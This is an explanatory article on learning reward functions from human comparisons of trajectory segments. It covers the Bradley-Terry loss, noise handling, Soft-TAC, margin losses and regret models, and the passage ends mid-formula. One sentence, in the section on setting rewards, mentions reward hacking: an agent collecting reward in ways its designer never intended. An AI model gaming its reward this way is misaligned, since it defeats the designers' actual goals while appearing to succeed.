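# Learning from human comparisons of trajectories in reinforcement learning, and the preference consistency loss

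## What does the human compare, and what is to be learned from it?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent on a person's judgements of which of two stretches of behaviour is better. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every step the agent takes, and somebody has to write the rule that produces those rewards. In the preference-based variety, a person instead watches pairs of short clips and picks the better clip in each pair, and a model learns to order the clips as the person did. Training reduces the preference consistency loss, which is small when the model's ordering matches the person's and grows when the two differ.

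### The vocabulary, by way of a backflip

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, a standard test body in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught it to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

Hopper's state at any instant consists of its height, the angles of its body and joints, and how fast each of these is changing. (An agent that sees only a camera image gets an observation, which may leave out part of the state.) An action is a set of torques, one for each of Hopper's three joints. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action given the state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$.

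A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number to each action in each state. The return of a trajectory adds these numbers up, usually with a discount on later ones:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is averaged over possible outcomes because both the policy and the environment may involve chance.

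A whole trajectory can be long and tedious to judge, so people usually compare short pieces of trajectories, called segments. For their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues used segments of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. A segment's partial return is the sum of the rewards within it.

So what should $r$ be for a backflip? A blog post about the same work, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), prints an answer that took its authors at the AI company two hours to write. In words, it is

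$$\text{backward spin} \times (1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{joint effort} + 0.05\,\text{backward speed}),$$

where joint effort is torque times joint velocity. The robot does flip under this formula. It has no term for landing on the foot, though, and it is hard to say why height should have a coefficient six times that of backward speed. By OpenAI's own account the resulting flip is a lot less elegant than the one Hopper learned from about 900 comparisons, which cost a person less than an hour. Some caution is in order, since the researchers gave those 900 answers themselves and also judged the elegance. But the two hours went on a task that anyone can recognise at a glance.

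Rewards are harder to set in other tasks. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, point to a medical study that set the reward for a patient's death at −60, a number that is hard to justify. In robot football, a corner is clearly worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but there is no obvious way to say by how much. A wrong number does harm because the agent maximises whatever reward it is given. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard reward for a simulated walker as a mixture of staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. They warn that a badly designed mixture invites reward hacking, where the agent collects reward in ways the designer never intended.

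### Why not a demonstration, or a score?

One way around the problem is to show the agent what to do. Imitation learning copies the demonstrator's actions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been a good choice. Both need somebody who can perform the task, and few people could control three joint torques well enough to produce a backflip.

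Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, consider a harder case, swarm robotics, where the goal is set for the whole swarm and it is unknown what each robot should do to achieve it. An expert therefore cannot demonstrate the robot's behavior or write its reward, but can often tell which of two runs went better. Because the robot produces the runs itself, the expert never asks for a movement it cannot make. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the person's role to that of a sports coach, whose advice helps athletes who perform far better than the coach could.

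Comparisons provide less information than demonstrations. A demonstration supplies an action for every time step, while a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so the 900 answers for Hopper would fit into 113 bytes. When demonstrations are available, it makes sense to use both. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that learn a rough reward from demonstrations and refine it with comparisons.

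Scores are the more serious alternative to comparisons. They would carry more information if a person could rate every flip out of ten by a consistent standard, but people seem to be bad at this. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less in making them, partly because a rater has to remember an absolute scale and the scale shifts. Trainers also tend to judge an action against the agent's current behaviour, so the same action can get different scores at different times. Zhang and colleagues report that a trainer may praise a slightly better action warmly while it is new and stop once the agent does it routinely.

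Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores, though they report no figures for this. They did measure how well a network learns from each kind of data. A program that knew the true reward supplied either the exact total for a segment or a comparison between two segments. Comparisons worked much better on the simulated robots, where the size of rewards varies a great deal, but neither kind of data was consistently better on Atari video games. Because no human took part, the test provides little evidence about how reliable people are.

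Comparisons also have drawbacks. The viewer must watch two clips to give one answer, and that answer doesn't indicate how much better the preferred clip was. The answer can reflect only what the viewer sees. The usual rewards for MuJoCo robots include a penalty for large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed it from their tasks because torque isn't visible in a video.

### The dataset

Each comparison adds one entry to the dataset, written $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$. The first two symbols stand for the segments that the person watched, and the preference label $\mu$ records the answer. In the format of Christiano and colleagues, the label is a pair of weights that add up to one.

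| The person's answer | Label $\mu$ |
|---|---|
| The first segment is better | (1, 0) |
| The second segment is better | (0, 1) |
| They are equally good | (½, ½) |
| Cannot compare them | none; the pair stays out of the dataset |

The answers in the two bottom rows look similar but have quite different effects. "Equal" pushes the model towards giving both segments the same partial return, while "cannot compare" leaves the model unchanged. The instructions told the paid labellers to call two clips a tie if they looked about the same, and to answer "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip. In a task where a pendulum should point upwards, the researchers expected many ties from pendulums that had fallen over and many "can't tell" answers from pendulums that had swung off the screen.

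A person might also decline to choose because they find two clips incomparable, which this format cannot record. Suppose one clip shows a high flip with a stumble at the end, and the other a low flip with a clean landing. A viewer may understand both clips and still not think that either is better or that they are equal. Fürnkranz and colleagues allow for this by defining preferences through a relation "at least as good as" between trajectories. If it holds in one direction only, the person has a strict preference; if it holds in both, the person is indifferent; if it holds in neither, the trajectories are incomparable. Their example is medical treatment, where one course may do better on one objective and worse on another. A reward function cannot represent incomparability, because two sums of rewards are either equal or one is larger. Leaving the pair out of the dataset does not help much,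 since a model trained on the remaining labels will still rank the two flips.

Datasets also differ in whether the two segments start from the same state. Some methods start both from the same state, so that any difference between them comes from the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues could not assume that the simulator would reset to any state, so their segments generally start from different ones. For example, one clip may begin with the robot in mid-air and the other with the robot lying on the ground. For the Atari games, they therefore told labellers to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

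Christiano and colleagues give the clearest definition of what is to be learned. A reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one segment to another whenever the first has the higher partial return under that function. The learner has to find such a function from the preferences. This definition assumes that people prefer segments with higher partial return. Other assumptions have been proposed, at least one of them earlier.

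### From psychology to robots

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that each item in a comparison makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve, and that a person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. Two items of similar average strength will then get mixed answers, and the proportion choosing each one shows how far apart those averages are, so many comparisons can yield a numerical scale. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model, in which the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference of their scores. The choice between these models may not matter much. Bewley and colleagues, who learn rewards in the form of decision trees, moved from a version of Thurstone's model to the Bradley-Terry model and found little change in the result.

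Reinforcement learning researchers took up the idea around 2011, and at first they disagreed about what to learn from the comparisons. Akrour and colleagues used them to learn a score for a whole run. Their robot demonstrated a policy, an expert ranked the run against earlier ones, a program fitted a score to the ranking, and the robot searched for a policy with a better score to demonstrate next. They grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and described each run by the share of time it spent in each. They could not base the score on the weights of the robot's neural network, because a tiny change in the weights can make a robot turn left where it used to turn right. The score was a weighted sum of the shares, and training added a penalty whenever the preferred run failed to beat the other by a fixed margin. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a rule for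 choosing which run to show the expert, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems, getting a car up a hill and scheduling a cancer treatment.

Fürnkranz and colleagues had their agent learn to rank the available actions in each state instead of scoring them. They argued that an agent can act well without knowing exact values, while knowing only the best action gives it no information about the alternatives. Their example was chess, where annotators have long marked moves as blunders or excellent without quantifying how bad a blunder is.

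Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, learned the policy directly. They assumed that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the run closer to what that policy would have done, with normally distributed noise in the answers, much as in Thurstone. They were also early in asking about snippets. Each query compared two runs from the same starting state, ten steps long in most tasks, or a few seconds of riding in a bicycle simulator. The expert in their experiments was a program, and Fürnkranz and colleagues likewise derived their preferences from known utilities, so neither paper shows how well its method works with human answers.

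The move to deep networks came in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used a neural network to learn a reward for every step, for robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and for Atari games seen as raw images. The closest earlier systems had handled tasks with about four degrees of freedom and rewards that were linear in hand-coded features. Using short clips helped keep the human time manageable. The 2017 experiments used roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the work of Akrour and colleagues, who had asked about whole trajectories, but less than ten times as much human time. The approach has since spread well beyond robots, and Yu and colleagues count the training of the language model InstructGPT among its uses.

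### What "consistency" means here

The name "preference consistency loss" has no single standard formula. Most papers write "preference loss" or "cross-entropy loss" and mean one particular version. Here the name covers any loss on disagreement between a learned model and the human labels. Bewley and colleagues compare two such losses. The 0-1 loss counts the pairs that the model fails to order as the person did. The negative log-likelihood also depends on the model's confidence. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of 51%, the 0-1 loss is zero and the negative log-likelihood is 0.67. At 99%, the negative log-likelihood drops to 0.01. The margin penalty of Akrour and colleagues is another such loss, and they also call weight vectors that agree with the expert's rankings "consistent" with them.

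"Consistency" has other meanings that are easy to confuse with this one. An annotator is also called consistent if they give the same answer when shown the same pair again, or if they prefer A to C after preferring A to B and B to C. This is a property of the labels alone, but it limits what a model can achieve. If a person picks the same clip of a pair only 80% of the time, the average log-likelihood loss on that pair cannot fall below about 0.50 for any model.

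A temporal consistency loss uses no labels. It penalises a network when its predictions are inconsistent over time, for example when its prediction of the next state differs from its encoding of that state once observed. A model of how Hopper moves could satisfy this loss perfectly without containing any information about people's preferences about backflips.

In statistics, a loss is consistent if minimising it leads to the right answer as the data grow without limit. Agreement with the labels does not guarantee this. If people choose between segments by a different rule from the one the loss assumes, the model can converge on the wrong scores, and more labels of the same kind will only bring it closer to them.

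## How does a set of comparisons become a loss?

A reward model $\hat r$ gives a number to one step at a time, while a person's answer is about a whole segment. The predicted partial return of a segment $\sigma$ connects the two:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

Christiano and colleagues left out the discount, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't mind when in the clip something good happens.

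### The cross-entropy loss

Let $d = \hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2)$ be the first segment's lead over the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers the first segment is

$$P = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first exponential gives the second form, the logistic function. It maps a lead of 0 to a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 to 73% and a lead of 5 to 99.3%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where a player 400 Elo points ahead has odds of about ten to one. A segment needs a lead of 2.3 for the same odds.

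The best reward model, on this view, is the one that makes the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product, and the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum to minimise:

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)} \big[\, \mu_1 \log P + \mu_2 \log(1-P) \,\big].$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two weights in the preference label. This is the cross-entropy loss, the standard version of the preference consistency loss. When the person made a clear choice, only one of the two terms is nonzero. If $d$ is now the chosen segment's lead, the loss on that pair is $\log(1+e^{-d})$. This is near zero when the chosen segment is far ahead and 0.693 when the two are level. Once the chosen segment is well behind, each further unit it falls behind adds about one to the loss.

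Training moves the rewards in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. For a single pair, the gradient with respect to the reward of any one step is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} = -(\mu_1 - P), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)} = \mu_1 - P.$$

The size of the correction is the gap between the label and the prediction, and every step in a segment gets the same correction. Suppose a person prefers a clip of Hopper in which a high flip ends in a stumble. The reward goes up for both the flip and the stumble, because the person judged only the clip as a whole. Only other comparisons, in which people reject clips that contain stumbles, can separate the two. The reward model is a network with shared parameters, so what it learns about one stumble carries over to similar ones.

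In a small example, clips A and B have three steps each, the model predicts partial returns of 1.0 for A and 2.0 for B, and the person prefers A. A's lead is −1, so the model assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.269, which is 0.731 below the label of 1. If the six step rewards can be adjusted directly, one gradient update with a step size of 0.1 raises each of A's rewards by 0.073 and lowers each of B's by 0.073.

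| | Before | After one gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted partial return of A | 1.000 | 1.219 |
| Predicted partial return of B | 2.000 | 1.781 |
| Probability that the person prefers A | 0.269 | 0.363 |
| Loss | 1.313 | 1.013 |

The model still ranks B first, and it would take two more updates of this size to put A ahead. Each update shifts the lead more when the clips are longer. With 60 time steps in each clip instead of three, the same step size would have shifted the lead by 8.8 rather than 0.44.

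Adding a constant to every reward does not change the loss when the two segments have the same length, because the constant cancels in $d$. Multiplying every reward by a constant greater than 1 does change the loss, because it makes the predictions more confident. If a model already orders every pair as people did, scaling up its rewards always lowers the loss further, so the rewards can grow without limit. Contradictory or mistaken labels stop this growth, because the loss is large when a confident prediction disagrees with a label. The size of the learned rewards therefore depends on how noisy the labels are.

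### Ties and careless answers

The same formula handles ties. For a pair labelled (½, ½), the correction is ½ − P, which is zero when the model rates the two segments equally. If the person had called A and B equally good, the loss would have been 0.813 and each of A's steps would have received a push of 0.231, about a third as strong. The loss on a tied pair cannot fall below 0.693, so a dataset with many ties has a high average loss even under a perfect model. Ties were fairly common when Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that knew the true Atari score, because often neither segment contained any points. They considered such ties informative as long as there were not too many.

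Mistakes are harder to accommodate. The Bradley-Terry model does allow for errors, but only where the choice is close. At a lead of 5 it expects a person to pick the worse clip about once in 150 comparisons, and at a lead of 10 about once in 22,000. A tired labeller who presses the wrong key does so much more often than that, however obvious the pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random, with either clip equally likely, and trained on the probability

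$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05.$$

Half of the random answers happen to be right, so this allows for a 5% error rate on even the easiest pair. In the example with A and B, the initial loss barely changes, dropping from 1.313 to 1.231. The difference is larger for answers that strongly contradict the model. $P'$ cannot fall below 0.05, so the loss on a single answer cannot exceed 3.00, whereas the plain loss has no upper limit. If the chosen clip is 5 behind, the correction falls from 0.99 under the plain loss to 0.11. The correction is strongest, at 0.63, when the chosen clip is about 1.5 behind. It weakens beyond that point, which in effect treats a very surprising answer as a probable mistake.

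### Counting errors, margins and the bell curve

A neural network can't be trained by gradient descent to minimise the number of misordered pairs, known as the 0-1 loss. A small change in the rewards usually changes no ordering, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Decision trees do not need a gradient, so Bewley and colleagues could use the 0-1 loss to grow theirs. Their algorithm tries every available split of every leaf and keeps the one that corrects the most misordered pairs. It stops when no single split helps or the tree reaches a size limit, and then a pruning stage merges leaves. Choosing splits this way worked better on most of their measures than an older rule, which chose splits to reduce the variance of the predicted rewards within each leaf. They also tried choosing splits by the log-likelihood, but found it far slower and more prone to overfitting.

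A hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-d)$, where $d$ is the chosen segment's lead, corrects every pair with the same strength until that lead reaches 1, then has no further effect. Akrour and colleagues used a fixed-margin penalty of this kind in 2011. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study a family of hinge losses that square or cube the shortfall, so that worse misorderings count for more. They also discuss a squared loss that targets a specific lead, so it also corrects pairs in which the chosen item is too far ahead.

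Thurstone's psychological model leads to the probit loss, in which the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$ replaces the logistic function. The two curves have nearly the same shape in the middle but differ in the tails. The normal curve assigns a much lower probability to a person preferring a trajectory that the model scores far below the other. Such a preference therefore adds more to the loss, and a single mislabelled pair can distort the trained model more.

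### Soft-TAC

A more recent loss starts from a measure of agreement. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, work with a score that compares a person's choices with the ordering that a reward function gives the same pairs. The score, TAC for short, is a form of Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for agreement between rankings. When there are no ties it equals

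$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{pairs ordered as the person did} - \text{pairs ordered the other way}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a reward function that gets 80% of pairs right scores 0.6.

The researchers first tried the TAC score as an aid for people who set rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. One of the researchers had picked the better clip in 148 pairs, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All eleven could see the return their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on those six participants' final weights landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a workload about 30% lower.

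The difference in landings is statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but results varied widely within each group. Without the score, four people's weights never produced a landing on the pad and the fifth person's did so 99% of the time. With it, the six rates were 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17% and 0%. A high score also didn't ensure success, since weights with a TAC of 0.68 produced no landings on the pad and others with 0.62 produced one every time. The work was still slow, taking participants 44 rounds of adjustment on average with the score and 50 without it.

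Muslimani and colleagues wanted a computer to do the adjusting, but TAC has the same flat gradient as the 0-1 loss. They replaced the sharp jump between "right" and "wrong" with a smooth S-shaped curve, the hyperbolic tangent, and called the result Soft-TAC. The loss on one clear answer is

$$1 - \tanh(\alpha d),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. Since $\tanh(x) = 2/(1+e^{-2x}) - 1$, this is exactly twice the probability that a Bradley-Terry model gives to the wrong answer, once every lead has been multiplied by $2\alpha$. Cross-entropy uses the logarithm of a probability, which can grow without limit. Soft-TAC uses the probability itself, so the loss on a pair never exceeds 2.

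The size of the gradient with respect to $d$ shows the consequences most clearly, because it measures how strongly each loss pushes a pair towards the person's ordering. The probit row uses $d/1.7$ so that its curve lies close to the logistic one.

| Loss on one clear answer | Chosen clip 5 behind | Chosen clip 1 behind | Chosen clip 2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-d})$ | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
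| Cross-entropy with 10% random answers | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Probit, $-\log\Phi(d/1.7)$ | 1.90 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-d)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Soft-TAC with $\alpha=1$ | 0.0002 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 0-1 loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the model scores the chosen clip 5 lower than the other, the better loss depends on whether the label is right. If the label is a mistake, Soft-TAC is better because it nearly ignores the pair, while cross-entropy pushes the model towards the mistake with nearly full force. But if the label is right and the model is wrong, which can easily happen early in training, Soft-TAC barely corrects the model. With the three-step clips and step size of the earlier example, cross-entropy would need 10 updates to put this pair in the right order, cross-entropy with 10% random answers about 25, and Soft-TAC about 4,600.

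That calculation treats the pair in isolation. In practice, other pairs usually change the same network parameters, and the optimiser used by Muslimani and colleagues rescales small gradients. A gentler curve would also help, since with $\alpha = 0.1$ the push on this pair would be about 0.08. Still, a loss that reduces the influence of large disagreements does so whether they come from a careless person or an untrained model.

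### How Soft-TAC performed

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a toy problem. Five items have the feature values 0 to 4, and the model learns one weight $w$. An item's reward is $w$ times its feature value. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher of two neighbouring items, and a fifth wrongly favours item 2 over item 4. With Soft-TAC, the weight rose to about 2.3 and the influence of the wrong label faded. With cross-entropy, the weight hardly grew, because the wrong pair pulled it down about as strongly as the four correct pairs pulled it up.

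The researchers seem too harsh in describing this as cross-entropy failing to cope with the noise. Minimising cross-entropy gives a weight of about 0.53, and any positive weight puts all five items in the correct order. An agent that maximised this reward alone would behave identically at 0.53 and at 2.3. The smaller weight reflects less confidence, which is reasonable when a fifth of the labels are wrong. The size of the weight would matter if the designer added the learned reward to other, fixed terms.

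The two losses performed similarly on ordinary benchmarks. For Lunar Lander, the researchers trained a reward model with eight weights on the 148 comparisons from the user study, ten times with each loss. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.29). Both sets of models fitted the labels about equally well, with an average TAC of 0.84 and 0.83. The environment's own reward function agreed with the labels less, with a TAC of 0.62, yet agents trained on it landed on the pad every time.

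The other two benchmarks used neural networks as reward models. The labels came from an existing dataset in which six or seven people had rated clips of each robot, and the researchers converted each person's ratings into thousands of pairwise preferences. In Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy (p = 0.055). Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven raters, though one rater accounts for well over half of the gap. In Hopper there was no real difference, with returns of 1,011 for Soft-TAC and 991 for cross-entropy. Agents trained with the true reward did far better than either, with returns of −3.5 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper. These datasets are also an easy test of robustness, because preferences derived from one person's ratings cannot contradict each other.

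The clearest gains came in *Gran Turismo 7*, a realistic racing game. To teach fast driving, the researchers generated 1,429 comparisons between recorded laps and labelled them automatically by lap time. The model learned only one weight, the reward for progress along the track, while every other term in the reward function stayed fixed. The researchers then trained a driving agent on each learned reward and tested it with all 552 cars in the game.

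| | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight on progress | about 7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average lap time (seconds) | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Incomplete laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| TAC on the comparisons | 0.97 | 0.965 | not reported |

Soft-TAC clearly did best on speed and reliability, and cross-entropy did worse than the default. Both learned rewards ordered almost exactly the same pairs correctly, but as in the toy problem, they differed in the size of the weight on progress. A few misordered laps kept the cross-entropy weight small. They did not hold back the Soft-TAC weight, which grew until progress dominated the other terms. A large weight on progress helps when the goal is speed. The experiment doesn't rule out that multiplying the cross-entropy weight by fourteen would have produced an equally fast car.

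The results for driving style were more mixed. Experts watched 79 recorded races and ranked them from aggressive to timid, which yielded 118 comparisons, and the model learned one weight for overtaking and another for avoiding collisions. For the aggressive style, Soft-TAC ordered more pairs correctly, with a TAC of 0.77 against an average of about 0.61. But its agents left the track about twice as often as the cross-entropy agents (7.9 times against 3.9), and they did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in a better position.

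For the timid style, Soft-TAC learned a collision penalty about three times as large as cross-entropy did, and its agents collided about once per race, compared with 2.5 times for the cross-entropy agents. That difference fell just short of significance. But both timid rewards had a negative TAC, around −0.3, so they ranked most pairs in the opposite order from the experts. The cars still drove timidly, presumably because a large collision penalty makes any driver cautious. This result is therefore little evidence that Soft-TAC learns preferences better.

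### The noise-tolerance theorem

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that wrong labels do not change which reward function Soft-TAC prefers. The proof relies on a symmetry. For any lead $d$, the loss under one label and the loss under the opposite label add up to 2:

$$\big(1-\tanh(\alpha d)\big) + \big(1+\tanh(\alpha d)\big) = 2.$$

Suppose the correct label would give a loss of $\ell$, and the label gets flipped with probability $\eta$. The expected loss is then

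$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(2-\ell) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell + 2\eta.$$

If every pair has the same flip rate and that rate is below one half, noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the best reward function stays the same.

People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, and the theorem covers this case under additional conditions. The factor $1-2\eta$ now differs between pairs, so noise gives some pairs more weight than others. If the model can't fit every pair, changing the weights can change which pairs it gets wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that some reward function in the model's range orders every correctly labelled pair correctly. It also lets $\alpha$ go to infinity, so that the loss for such a function is exactly zero on every pair, regardless of the weights.

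Both assumptions are far from the experimental conditions. All the experiments used $\alpha = 1$, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity Soft-TAC turns back into the 0-1 loss, whose gradient is useless for training. Requiring a model to be able to order every pair correctly is also a strong assumption, especially when the model has only one or two weights. The timid driving model agreed with only about 36% of the labels. The theorem also requires the right answer to be the more likely one on every pair. A camera angle that makes a bad landing look good would violate this, because most viewers would make the same mistake. Finally, the theorem describes the best possible reward function given unlimited data, and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

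Cross-entropy lacks the symmetry, so this proof does not apply to it, but it can still recover the right ordering from noisy labels. If people unanimously preferred clip A but 20% of the labels were flipped, a sufficiently flexible model would minimise cross-entropy by predicting 80% for A, which still puts A ahead by 1.4. The flipped labels lower the model's confidence without changing the ordering. They can change the ordering when the model is too limited to fit each pair separately.

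### Does a lower loss mean fewer misordered pairs?

Statisticians have long relied on the assumption that a learner can choose from all possible functions. Under that assumption, classical results show that minimising a smooth loss also minimises errors. A neural network of a given size can represent only some functions, so Mohri and Zhong ask how much of the guarantee still holds for networks. They focus mainly on language models, but their argument applies to any model that scores two items and compares them.

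Every misordered pair has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.693, so the share of misordered pairs can be at most the average loss divided by 0.693. An average loss of 0.07 therefore means at most 10% errors. This limit contradicts the abstract of *Mind the Gap*, if read literally, which claims that ranking error can stay high even when the loss goes to zero. But real labels are noisy, and the loss rarely gets near zero. At 0.50, the lowest possible loss for a person who repeats a choice only 80% of the time, the limit allows 72% errors, which is too weak to be useful. The more relevant number is the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the lowest loss that a network of its kind could achieve.

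Their theorem is about this excess. If two clips are so alike that no network in the class can give them predicted returns more than 0.01 apart, but people always prefer the first, the best achievable loss on the pair is 0.688. A network that gives every clip the same score has a loss of 0.693, so its excess is only 0.005. But it never scores the preferred clip higher, which Mohri and Zhong count as an error rate of 100%. As the clips become more alike, the excess approaches zero while the error rate stays at 100%. So no formula can guarantee, for every possible dataset, that a small excess means a small error rate.

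The argument is sound, but its dataset consists entirely of one nearly indistinguishable pair. It shows that no guarantee can hold in all cases, but not how many errors a network makes on ordinary clips. Mohri and Zhong also prove that, for a finite dataset, driving the cross-entropy to zero removes all ranking errors if the labels never contradict each other and the network can order all the pairs correctly and scale up its scores freely.

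Other work has obtained guarantees by making assumptions about people's preferences. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) considers choices between two actions in the same state and adds a condition on how clear-cut the preferences are, ranging from no restriction to answers without noise. The clearer the preferences, the stronger the guarantee that an agent using the learned reward will choose well. The agent can choose well even if the reward model is not accurate everywhere, as long as the model identifies the better action. Mohri and Zhong's near-identical clips are the opposite case, because everyone gives the same answer but the network can hardly distinguish the clips.

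Their remedy is to subtract a margin $\gamma$ from each pair's lead $d$. Cross-entropy becomes $\log(1+e^{-(d-\gamma)})$, so a pair needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. With a margin of 1, a correctly ordered pair with a lead of 1 still has a loss of 0.693, and the gradient with respect to $d$ has magnitude 0.50 instead of 0.27. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess ranking error is at most the excess of this new loss, divided by a constant that grows with the margin, plus a term for how far the network falls short of the margin.

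That further term is almost 1 for the pair of near-identical clips, because a network that can separate them by only 0.01 cannot come close to a margin of 1. The new bound therefore allows an error rate of nearly 100% on the example that motivated it. The margin is useful because it shows the difficulty as a separate quantity, but it does not help a network distinguish clips when it cannot represent their differences.

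A fixed margin also has a drawback, because it pushes the network to predict large differences between clips that are practically the same. Mohri and Zhong suggest a margin that grows with the distance between the two items. In their tests on a language model, the varying margin raised the share of test pairs that met their target lead from 58% without a margin to 72%. They measured distance between pieces of text, so anyone applying the idea to robots would first have to decide how to measure the distance between two trajectories.

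Mohri and Zhong's analysis also leads to a ranking of losses in which Soft-TAC does badly. When a network's scores have a limited range, the guarantee is tighter for losses that penalise bad misorderings more steeply. If the largest lead the network can produce is 2 and the margin is 4, the bound allows an error rate of up to 22% with a cubed hinge loss and 53% with cross-entropy. The guarantee is weakest for losses with a ceiling. Soft-TAC has such a ceiling, and although Mohri and Zhong do not discuss it, their formula gives 98%. However, the steepness that tightens the guarantee also increases the effect of a wrong label. On a mislabelled pair with a deficit of 5, the gradient of the cubed hinge is more than a hundred times as large as that of cross-entropy.

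## Do people judge a trajectory by its total reward?

Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and Soft-TAC all depend on the difference in partial return between two segments. Using this difference assumes that people judge a segment by adding up the rewards within it and ignore where the agent ends up.

A robot in a corridor loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, where the run ends. Two clips both start three steps from the goal and last two steps. In clip A the robot walks towards the goal and ends one step from it, while in clip B it walks away and ends five steps from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split between them, although nearly everyone would pick A. If people always pick A, the true reward of −1 per step doesn't give the lowest loss, because a reward model can fit the answers better by giving steps towards the goal a higher reward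 than steps away from it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, base their argument on pairs like this one. In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that is about to crash but escapes with only a scrape. Only the second clip shows damage, so it has the lower partial return, but most viewers would probably prefer it.

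### Regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_T)\Big).$$

The part in brackets is the segment's total reward plus the highest total reward achievable after it. The preference model keeps the logistic curve and changes only the lead, which becomes $d = \text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)$.

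| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the start, $V^*(s_0)$ | −3 | −3 |
| Best return from the end, $V^*(s_T)$ | −1 | −5 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted share of choices, partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted share of choices, regret | 98% | 2% |

Clip B has a regret of 4 because each step away adds two points, one for the step and one for undoing it. The two models would have agreed if both clips had started in the same state and run until the task ended, because no more reward could be earned after either clip.

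When outcomes involve chance, Knox and colleagues compare the action with the best available action, and leave the luck out:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

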